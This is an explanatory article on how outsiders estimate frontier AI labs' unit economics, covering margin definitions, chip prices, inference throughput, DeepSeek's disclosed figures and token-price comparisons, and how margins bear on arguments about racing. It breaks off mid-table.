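# Estimating the unit economics of frontier AI labs from outside, and what the estimates imply for racing

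## What unit economics means for an AI lab

Unit economics compares what a business earns from a single sale with what that sale costs to supply. The difference is what the business has left to pay for everything else. For a frontier AI lab, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, the usual unit is the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, measure use of their models in tokens and price much of it that way. Labs produce tokens for users through inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training, which creates the model, is a separate, earlier expense.

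Investors study these figures to learn whether the labs can pay for themselves. People who work on AI safety want to know whether money pushes labs into racing, that is, into developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, than they would if they had no rivals. Both groups argue about margins but often mean different things by the word. The same lab in the same year can have a healthy margin under one definition and a heavy loss under another.

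### Where the money comes from

Metered sales brought Anthropic $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. The customer pays one price per million tokens of input (the text sent to the model) and a higher price per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). For Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's larger models, the prices in late 2026 were $4 and $20, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. A programming job that takes 500,000 tokens of input and produces 50,000 tokens of output would therefore cost $2 for the input and $1 for the output, before any discount for reused input or for work that can wait. Agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, may call the model many times in one job, so a customer's bill can grow without any new users.

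Subscriptions made up the other 21%. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and the Max plans $100 or $200. Each subscriber pays a fixed fee, but the cost of serving them depends on how much they use. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance every day may cost more to serve than the fee, while one who forgets about the subscription costs almost nothing. OpenAI also earns revenue from advertising, which Sacra estimated at an annualized $1 billion in August 2026. Anthropic has no plan to sell advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

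A lab can sell its models directly or through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share of the price. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. For 2025, 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relayed a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold. Anthropic counts the customer's whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a marketing cost, arguing that it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Accountants call this the "principal versus agent" question, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the US securities regulator would scrutinize it closely.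 The choice of method doesn't affect profit in dollars, but it changes every margin, because a margin is a share of revenue.

### Where the money goes

Compute, meaning time on AI chips, is a lab's largest expense. Labs use it to run models for paying and free users (inference), to train new models, and to run the experiments that precede training, many of which fail. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

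How a lab divides its compute between training and serving is hard for outsiders to see. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief said the company uses its chips "fungibly", meaning that the same chips develop models, help its own staff and serve customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the total compute bill what serving costs. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but that spending covered training as well as serving.

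The next costs after compute are staff, whom labs pay partly in equity, then sales and administration, and then the share of revenue owed to partners. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly owes Microsoft about 20% of its revenue.

### Four measures of one invented lab

A hypothetical lab with round numbers shows how far the measures can diverge. The lab sells one model at a time and replaces it every year. It has $10 billion in revenue, including $2.5 billion from sales through cloud marketplaces, which keep a fifth of that $2.5 billion.

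| One year's accounts | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Compute for paying users | 4 |
| Compute for free users | 1 |
| Cloud marketplaces' share | 0.5 |
| Customer support | 0.5 |
| Sales and administration | 1 |
| Compute for training and experiments | 4.5 |
| Research staff | 1.5 |
| All costs | 13 |

Serving margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the compute used to serve customers. Counting only paying customers, it is (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. On this measure the lab has an excellent business, because it spends 40 cents on compute for each dollar of sales.

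Gross margin is revenue minus everything the company books as cost of revenue, expressed as a share of revenue, so it depends on what the company chooses to book there. If the invented lab books compute for paying users and customer support, its gross margin is 55%. If it also books the cost of free users and the marketplaces' share, the margin drops to 40%, though the business is the same. Real estimates involve the same choices. Sevilla and colleagues counted the cost of OpenAI's free users but left out Microsoft's share, which they saw as a division of profits between partners, while acknowledging that normal accounting would include it.

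Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including research and training. The invented lab spends $13 billion to earn $10 billion, so its operating margin is −30%. This measure leaves less room for choice about which costs to count, but still some. Anthropic's operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 was 15% excluding share-based pay and charitable contributions made in shares, and −3% including them. Net loss, the figure most headlines report, is an even worse guide. Anthropic's was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Strauss and O'Reilly traced $94.3 billion of that to non-cash losses on convertible notes and similar contracts, which grew more valuable as the company did.

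Lifecycle profit is what a single model earns while the lab sells it, minus what it cost to develop. Suppose the invented lab spent $2 billion last year developing the model it now sells. This year the model brings in $10 billion and costs $7 billion to serve, support and sell, which leaves $3 billion. Subtracting the development cost gives a lifecycle profit of $1 billion. The lab still reports an operating loss of $3 billion this year, because it also spent $6 billion on research for the next model, which has no revenue yet.

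For a lab that sells one model at a time, operating profit equals lifecycle profit minus the growth in development spending from one model to the next. Here, operating profit is 1 − (6 − 2) = −3. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have claimed that each of their companies' models covers its own costs and that the losses come from building a bigger successor.

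The claim is sensitive to the model's lifetime and its development cost. If a rival's release draws the invented lab's customers away after six months, the model earns only $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion spent developing it. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that something like this happened to GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced as its leading model after four months. The development cost is uncertain because there is no clean way to assign research to one model. It could include failed experiments, or earlier models whose methods the new one inherited. Adding $2 billion of inherited research would leave the invented lab's model with a $1 billion loss, even if it kept its customers for its full expected lifetime.

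### Average and marginal cost

Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units sold. Marginal cost is what one more unit adds to the total. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coffee shop that pays $6,000 a month in rent and $2 a cup for beans, and sells each cup for $4. The marginal cost is always $2, but the average cost falls from $26 a cup when the shop sells 250 cups a month to $3 when it sells 6,000. The shop loses money at first, even though it makes $2 on every cup, and becomes profitable as it sells more. Adding customers would not make a firm like MoviePass profitable, because the cinema subscription service paid more for tickets than it charged its members.

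A lab's marginal cost, meaning the cost of serving the next million tokens, depends on whether it has spare chips. Suppose the invented lab sells 2,000 trillion tokens in its year. Per million tokens, it then averages $5 in revenue, $2 in compute for paying users, and $6.50 in total costs. If it has idle chips it has already paid for, the next million tokens cost almost nothing to serve. If every chip is busy and extra capacity rents at double the usual price, they cost $4. An offer of $3 per million from a large customer is therefore worth taking in a slack month but loses money in a busy one. A lab that sold everything at $3 would cover its serving costs but not its research.

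Both situations occur. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills them. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above its long-term ones. A lab can also take chips from its researchers to serve customers. This delays its next model, but the delay doesn't appear on any invoice.

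Training is a fixed cost, like the coffee shop's rent, because it stays the same whether the finished model answers one question or a trillion. Lee uses the shop to explain why growing losses need not be a bad sign. When the owner opens two new branches in month 13, the first shop earns $500, each new one loses $5,500, and the chain posts a record loss of $10,500 even though every branch is on course to make money. But an AI lab is in a weaker position than the shop, because a model goes out of date in months, while a coffee shop that has found its customers can go on serving them for years. Sevilla and colleagues call frontier models "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". Lorica noted that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue.

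A lab therefore pays the fixed cost again with every model. If the invented lab stopped all research, its operating margin would rise from −30% to 30% and stay there until customers found something better. Whether to treat training as an investment or a running cost is partly a judgement about how long a lab could stop research before its sales fell, which depends on the competition.

### Why outsiders had to estimate

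Private companies in the United States need not publish their accounts, and until 2026 every large independent American lab was private. Labs inside bigger companies, such as Google DeepMind, were no easier to assess, because the parent company's accounts combine their finances with those of its other businesses. Outsiders had to rely on chip prices, price lists, press leaks and remarks by chief executives, who have reasons to sound confident.

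Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator, the first step towards a share sale, but a confidential draft makes no numbers public. The research firm SemiAnalysis responded by estimating Anthropic's accounts from the bottom up, by product and customer type. That summer, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* still listed audited earnings, gross margin and cash flow among the things investors lacked.

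Audited numbers then came from a leak and a public filing. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* drew on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited third-quarter results. Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, had gone public earlier in the year on a much smaller scale.

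Anthropic's prospectus ended some of the guesswork, but the company did not disclose how many tokens it processes or what a token costs it, so outsiders still have to estimate its unit economics per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want the regulator to require both figures, much as it requires oil producers to report the average cost of a barrel.

### How margins enter arguments about racing

Margins appear in two arguments about racing, and the two pull in opposite directions.

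According to the thin-margin argument, a lab that keeps little of each dollar has no slack for safety. Safety spending covers the staff, compute, testing time and forgone sales that a lab devotes to reducing harm from its models, and most of it earns nothing in the quarter when the lab pays for it. A lab short of money cannot easily save on chips, because it owes many of its compute commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Sacra reports that Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Buying less capacity is also dangerous, because too little sends customers to competitors, though too much erodes margins (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Nor can the lab easily save on research, where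 Lorica observes that cuts might lift margins for a while but could give rivals an opening. On this argument, safety teams and the weeks of testing before a release are therefore among the few things a lab can trim without losing customers at once. Lorica and Kahn do not draw this conclusion themselves, and it is the step in the argument that needs evidence.

A lab's financial slack can come from investors as well as from sales. Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. A lab with that much in reserve can afford a safety team whatever its operating margin. The thin-margin argument then has to depend on investors, who provide the money because they expect the lab to stay near the front. A lab that slows down may lose that funding.

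One argument is that high margins encourage racing because they raise the profit from taking a rival's business. If a lab keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales, then taking $1 billion of business from a rival by releasing first is worth $600 million. At a margin of 10% it is worth $100 million, and the lab has less reason to skip a month of testing. The gain is larger if the winner keeps the market. Lee notes that technology markets often reward the leader far more than its competitors, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that anyone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly all paid work would expect trillions of dollars to be at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The weakness of this argument is that a lab with secure profits can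 also afford to wait, and if its customers are slow to switch, it loses little business by waiting.

Both arguments assume that managers act on financial incentives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of AI. It is uncertain how much weight that duty would carry in a bad quarter, and Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

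The disagreement matters most when margins fall, as in a price war. On the thin-margin view, a price war makes racing worse because every lab has less to spare, while on the fat-margin view it should ease racing because there is less to win. But the two views are mostly about different margins. How much a lab can spare depends on its operating margin and cash in the bank, while the value of an extra sale depends on marginal cost, for which serving margin is a rough proxy. The invented lab has a serving margin of 60% and an operating margin of −30%, so it has good reason to hurry and no profits to fund a delay.

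## Cost estimates built from chip prices and throughput

Anyone who knows what a set of chips costs per hour, and how many tokens it processes per second, can work out what a token costs to serve:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the chips × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Throughput is the number of tokens the chips generate per second while working, and utilisation is the share of paid-for time in which they do useful work. An eight-chip server that rents for $16 an hour and generates 22,300 tokens a second produces about 80 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 20 cents. If the server is idle half the time, the cost doubles to 40 cents.

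The speed in this example has been achieved in practice. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team ran a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek on 96 NVIDIA H100 chips, reached 22,300 output tokens a second on each group of eight, and arrived at the same cost of 20 cents. The team could do this because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models private, so an outsider estimating what Claude costs to run has to guess at its design or substitute an open model that seems similar.

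### The price of a chip-hour

The hourly price of a chip can mean what it costs the owner or what the owner charges a renter. The owner's cost is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, plus power, housing and upkeep. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* put this cost at $1 to $2.50 an hour for a large cloud company on most NVIDIA chips. A month later, Akash Network, which rents out computing power, reported median on-demand rents about three to four times as high.

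| NVIDIA chip, oldest design first | Owner's cost per hour, July 2026 | Median on-demand rent per hour, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | $3.38 |
| H200 | $1.22 | $4.47 |
| B200 | $1.73 | $6.22 |
| B300 | $2.26 | $7.98 |

A lab that signs a contract for several years probably pays a price between the two columns. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so SemiAnalysis surveys cloud companies and their customers to track prices for terms from one month to five years (SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*).

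Rental prices also change quickly. The B200 rented for $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 six weeks later, according to Tunguz (2026). In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median for the newest group of chips rises from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group falls from $1.77 to $1.06. Most 2025 estimates assumed $2 for an H100, but by October 2026 IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at several providers and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon. An old estimate reused without updating its chip price may therefore be off by a factor of two from that input alone.

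The owner's cost is partly a judgement, because nobody yet knows how long these chips will stay useful. Goedecke thinks the common assumption of three years is wrong and that the chips probably last longer. Spreading the purchase price over five years instead of three would cut the yearly hardware charge by 40%.

### Why the same chip can be fast or slow

Throughput varies far more than price, partly because a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it writes, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) from memory. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) attributes the higher price of output to this physical difference. Claude Opus 4.8 cost five times as much per token for writing as for reading.

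Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, built a model of the process. In the simplest version, from Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, one chip serves a batch of users at once, writing one token for each of them at every step. The step takes as long as the slower of two operations:

time per step = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters / memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users in the batch / arithmetic speed)

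An H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, is about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. The chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, where each parameter takes up two bytes. A small model with 8 billion parameters therefore occupies 16 billion bytes, which take 4.8 milliseconds to fetch. With one user, the chip has to fetch the whole model for each token, so it generates 206 tokens a second, and at $2 an hour a million tokens cost $2.69. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

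Adding users costs almost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch, at about 300 users. By then, with the same chip, model and rent, the cost has fallen to just under one cent per million tokens. This is an ideal case, but it shows why a service with too few customers to fill large batches can't match the costs of a popular one.

Larger models need several chips working together, and the chips lose time exchanging results. These models also tend to use a design called mixture of experts, which splits most of the model into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. The arithmetic shrinks in proportion, but memory traffic shrinks much less, because different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, a batch of b users will on average need a share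 of the experts equal to 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. If s is 16, one user needs 6% of the experts, 16 users need 64%, and 64 users need 98%. At 64 users, the chips are fetching almost the whole model, yet each expert processes tokens from only four users on average. A provider therefore needs far more simultaneous users to reach the same economies of scale, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out.

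Batching spreads the cost of reading a model's parameters across users, but long conversations add a cost that it can't spread. Each conversation has its own KV cache, a working memory of the text so far, and in conventional designs the chips read all of it again for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculated that the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 36 billion bytes. At $2 per chip-hour, reading it for every new token costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many users there are. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache to about a sixth of the size.

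A provider can also save this memory and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. This caching matters most for agents, which resend a growing history at every step. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, which draws on recorded sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that cached text can make up more than 95% of what such an agent sends. An estimate that assumes every input token is processed from scratch will badly overstate the cost of serving agents.

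Finally, the provider chooses how fast to generate each user's answer. Serving fewer users per chip makes answers faster but raises the cost per token. On one NVIDIA system, SemiAnalysis measured a cost per million tokens of about $0.06 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and its close relatives at 64 tokens a second per user, $0.33 at 103, and $0.70 at 141. Between the slowest and fastest of these settings, speed roughly doubled, cost rose about twelvefold, and the number of simultaneous users fell from about 1,200 to 27.

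### DeepSeek's own figures

In early 2025, DeepSeek published an account of its serving system that covered the 24 hours from noon on 27 February. It is the only large case in which a lab has published figures for tokens, chips and throughput together.

DeepSeek's service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight chips each, or 1,814 chips. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for export to China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day's bill was 1,814 × 24 × $2, or $87,072. The service processed 608 billion input tokens that day, 342 billion of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek priced all of these tokens at the rates for R1, its reasoning model. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those rates.

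| | Tokens (billion) | R1 price per million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, from cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, new | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. Subtracting the chip bill leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. A profit margin is a share of revenue, so it can't exceed 100%, and here it is $474,955 / $562,027, or about 85%. Headlines repeated the 545% figure as though it were the margin.

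The 85% margin assumes that customers paid R1 prices for every token, which they did not. DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave discounts at night. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* quoted DeepSeek's statement that actual revenue was "substantially" lower, but DeepSeek did not give the amount. If customers had paid R1 prices for half the tokens and nothing for the rest, the margin would have been 69%. If they had paid for a quarter, it would have been 38%, and at about 15% the service would have only just covered the cost of its chips.

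The cost figures are better supported than the revenue figures because readers can check them against throughput. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* gives 73,700 input tokens a second for each server that reads prompts and 14,800 output tokens a second for each one that writes responses. At those rates, reading 608 billion tokens in a day takes 95.5 servers and writing 168 billion takes 131.4, for a total of 226.9, almost exactly the number DeepSeek said it used. The calculation also shows that a translation, DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), is wrong to give the throughput per chip, since 28 servers would then have been enough.

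The agreement also means that these averages cover every hour in the bill, including slack periods, so the formula needs no further allowance for utilisation. It gives a cost of 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. The LMSYS team's figure for output is lower, at 20 cents, but its test used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek was serving real customers whose conversations averaged almost 5,000 tokens.

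Two features of the DeepSeek service kept its costs down. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second. Erdil calculated that serving the same model at 116 tokens a second would cost $1.10 per million output tokens, also at $2 per chip-hour. The bill also left out idle chips. Johnny Lee noted in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* that demand peaked at 2,224 chips. If DeepSeek had paid for all of them around the clock, its daily bill would have been $106,752 and its theoretical margin 81%.

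Lee's title is the question that DeepSeek's disclosure raised for many people. DeepSeek had shown that a large and fairly capable model could cost well under a dollar per million tokens to serve, while American labs were charging many times that. But its figures apply to those labs only if their models are similar in size and design, which DeepSeek could not establish.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks now supply throughput figures for dozens of combinations of model, chip and software. MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts results from the companies that make or rent out the hardware. In its April 2026 round, 288 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2,494,310 tokens a second in the "offline" test and 1,555,110 in the "server" test (StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*). Throughput was almost 40%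 lower in the server test because it sends requests over time and limits the delay, while the offline test has no deadline for individual answers.

The server result comes to 5,400 tokens a second per chip. At an owner's cost of $2.31 an hour, a million tokens cost 12 cents. At $7.98 an hour, the August rent for the closely related B300, they cost 41 cents. Both estimates go out of date quickly. NVIDIA reported that new software and tuning had raised throughput on the same hardware to as much as 2.7 times its earlier level in six months, cutting the cost per token by more than 60%.

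SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX, which was originally called InferenceMAX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) described the second version in February 2026. The benchmark tests open models continuously and reports a full range of speeds instead of a single record speed. The third version, from August 2026, added AgentX, a test that replays the pattern of 393 recorded Claude Code sessions with the content removed. This workload is much closer to what Anthropic sells than short, unrelated prompts are.

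Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, may be the most useful model in SemiAnalysis' data for judging American labs. Quilici and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable 5, which they place in the same size range. On a rack of GB300 chips, serving Kimi K3 to agents costs $0.054 per million tokens at 107 tokens a second per user and $0.22 at 318, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*.

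Estimating the margin requires the cost of a whole request and the price of that same request, including any discount for cached text. The $0.054 cost per million tokens is an average over all tokens, and the median request in AgentX has about 320 input tokens, most of them cached, for each output token. Comparing $0.054 directly with an output price of $25 gives a margin of 99.8%. Assigning the whole cost to the output tokens gives about $17 per million and a margin of 31%. Both margins are wrong because they leave out what the lab charges for input.

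Hardware affects the cost per token more than its price suggests. B300 and GB300 chips cost their owners nearly the same per hour, but at 76 tokens a second per user, Kimi K3 costs $0.14 per million tokens on the B300 and $0.036 on the GB300, where 72 chips work as one system (SemiAnalysis). On the older H200, it costs $4.85 at every speed shown, because the test system could serve only about one user at a time. Software is part of the reason. Quilici and colleagues report that engineers had not adapted their programs to run so large a model on older chips. A lab that designs its own serving software for a model it knows in advance may have much lower costs.

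Test settings can affect a cost estimate more than everything else combined. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports a cost of $0.011 per million tokens for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 chips, with agent traffic and 50 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports $1.41 for V4 Pro on the same kind of chip, with unrelated 8,000-token prompts and 200 tokens a second. The second figure is more than a hundred times the first, and someone who wanted a low or a high estimate could accurately cite whichever one suited them.

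AgentX also measures a machine that its operators keep busy for an hour, whereas a lab needs spare capacity for the busiest part of the day. Marketing claims often omit this difference. NVIDIA used the first InferenceMAX results to claim that a $5 million system could earn $75 million from selling tokens, a "15x return on investment". Customers would have to buy every token the system could generate, at the price NVIDIA assumed, until it had earned that much.

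### A back-of-the-envelope estimate and its critics

In 2025 the software developer Martin Alderson used the formula to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic were not losing money on inference. Alderson used DeepSeek V3 as the stand-in, priced an H100 at $2 an hour, counted only raw compute, and called the result "napkin math" (Neon Vagabond's *LLMs are profitable* reproduces the text). Assuming that memory bandwidth limited throughput, Alderson estimated that 72 chips would cost $144 an hour and process 46.8 billion input tokens in that time, or $0.003 per million (quoted by lennxa in *Are OpenAI and Anthropic Really Losing Money on Inference?*).

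That number is too low to be physically possible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and needs two operations per parameter, so a million tokens take 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision. Processing the tokens therefore takes at least 37 seconds of chip time, which costs 2 cents, almost seven times Alderson's figure. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck when a chip processes a long prompt, whereas memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates output. DeepSeek's actual cost per million input tokens was 6 cents, with more than half of those tokens coming from cache.

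In the forum discussion *Are OpenAI and Anthropic losing money on inference?*, a commenter called chillee said the maths was wrong, but answered "No" when someone asked whether the labs were probably losing money on inference. At least for this critic, the badly wrong estimate of input cost did not overturn the conclusion, because the labs' prices were so far above any plausible cost. Another participant added that customers who want long contexts, quick responses or privacy guarantees make it hard to keep chips evenly loaded.

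Other readers objected to the question itself. In *Are OpenAI and Anthropic Losing Money on Inference?*, the commenter JCM9 compared the argument to calling an apartment building profitable because the rents cover its running costs, while ignoring the mortgage. The point is fair about operating margin, but Alderson was estimating serving margin.

Alderson returned to the subject in 2026, after a claim spread that a heavy user of Claude Code cost Anthropic $5,000 a month. The figure came from Cursor and was what such a user would cost Cursor, which buys access to Claude at or near Anthropic's list prices. Alderson's *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user* put Anthropic's own cost at "perhaps $500 max". Alderson was right that people had confused a price with a cost, but the $500 is still an outsider's estimate.

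### Revenue per megawatt

As a shortcut that doesn't involve tokens, analysts compare a lab's revenue per megawatt with the cost of a megawatt of computing. They use megawatts because a data centre's electrical power limits how many chips it can run. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who in August 2026 put the cost at $10 million to $15 million and said that Anthropic's revenue had "gone as high as $50 million per megawatt". If these are yearly amounts, they imply a margin of 70% to 80%.

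The cost estimate of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year is plausible. SemiAnalysis runs its benchmark on more than 1,000 chips of mixed types that draw about 2 megawatts, or roughly 500 chips per megawatt. At that density, the estimate equals about $2.30 to $3.40 per chip-hour, which is between what newer chips cost their owners and what they rent for on demand.

The method is attractive because it doesn't require guessing the model size, batch size or conversation length, all of which revenue already reflects. But it does require the number of megawatts that earned the revenue. Anthropic's total power is too large a divisor, because its chips also do research, and outsiders don't know the split. A hypothetical lab with $5 billion in yearly revenue and 200 megawatts, half of it serving customers, earns $25 million per megawatt overall and $50 million per serving megawatt. At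 the same cost of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, dividing by total power gives a margin of 40% to 60%, while dividing by serving power gives 70% to 80%.

Patel also said that a lab spending $10 on inference capacity gets $50 of revenue and can spend all of the profit on training. That may be accurate as an average, but it holds for the next megawatt only if customers are waiting for the capacity at current prices. The phrase "as high as" also suggests that $50 million was a peak. Tunguz compared the implied margin with Anthropic's first profitable quarter, in which the company made $559 million on $10.9 billion of revenue, an operating margin of 5% after training and staff costs.

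Artificial Analysis's *AA-AgentPerf*, a newer hardware benchmark that also replays coding sessions, reports throughput per megawatt. These figures could eventually let outsiders check one method against the other, but only for open models.

### How the errors combine

Outsiders can't see a private model's parameter count, batch size or utilisation, or the chip price the lab negotiated. Benchmarks of open models narrow the range for each, but they don't show what a particular lab does. Goedecke writes of model size that "Nobody outside the AI labs really knows".

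If each of these four inputs could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of four. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On the logarithmic scale, four equal errors therefore combine to √4, or 2, times a single error, which corresponds to a factor of 2², or four.

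Suppose a lab has an estimated serving margin of 80%, meaning that it spends an estimated 20 cents on compute for each dollar of sales. If the true cost is a quarter of the estimate, it is 5 cents and the margin is 95%. If the true cost is four times the estimate, it is 80 cents and the margin is 20%. With that much uncertainty, an estimate of "about 80%" could describe anything from a modestly profitable business to an extremely profitable one.

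The errors may not be independent either. If a model is bigger than outsiders think, its parameters take up more memory and leave less for conversations, so the batch is probably smaller too, and both errors make the estimate too low. If all four errors were in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of sixteen. Some errors offset each other. Using the owner's cost of a chip makes the estimate too low for a lab that rents, while assuming public software makes it too high for a lab with better engineers.

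Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, which implies a gross margin of about 70% at Opus 4.8's price of $25. Rolfes labels the cost inputs as assumptions. If the true cost is within a factor of four of $7, it could be anywhere from $1.75 to $28, and the margin from 93% to −12%. With that much uncertainty, the central estimate of the margin would have to be above 75% to rule out a loss on serving.

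Comparisons over time are safer, because an unknown that stays fixed cancels out. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* found that the cost of serving the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to agents on B200 chips fell 53% within two months of 2 October 2026. The percentage is the same whether a B200 costs $1.73 or $6.22 an hour, as long as the same price applies to both dates.

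## Cost estimates inferred from token prices

The prices companies charge for access to models with public designs offer a way to estimate serving costs without guessing at chips and batch sizes. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and sell access to. Dozens of companies, known as hosts, now run it and sell access.

The inference goes like this. If one host charges far more than it spends, another can undercut it with the identical product, so competition should push the price towards the cost of serving. A closed model of similar size should cost about as much to serve, because the chips do similar work for each token. If the closed model sells for more, the difference is margin:

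implied serving margin = 1 − (price of the open model / price of the closed model)

If a job costs $3 on the open model and $10 on the closed one, the implied margin on the closed model is 70%. The host's $3 price also has to cover staff, idle chips and profit, so unless the host is losing money, its compute costs less than $3 and the implied margin is at least 70%.

### An example with late 2026 prices

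In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November at $8 and $40 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). For the open model Kimi K3, the host Doubleword charges $3 and $15, the same as Moonshot's own price in August. Another host, Relace, charged $0.65 and $13 in October.

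The table shows prices for two pieces of work, a programming job and an agent request. The programming job has 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, with nothing cached. The agent request matches the median in SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, with 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Its price is based on the assumption that 95% of the input comes from cache, and the agent column includes the extra 25% Anthropic charges for storing new text in its cache.

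| Model and seller | Input | Cached input | Output | Programming job | Agent request |
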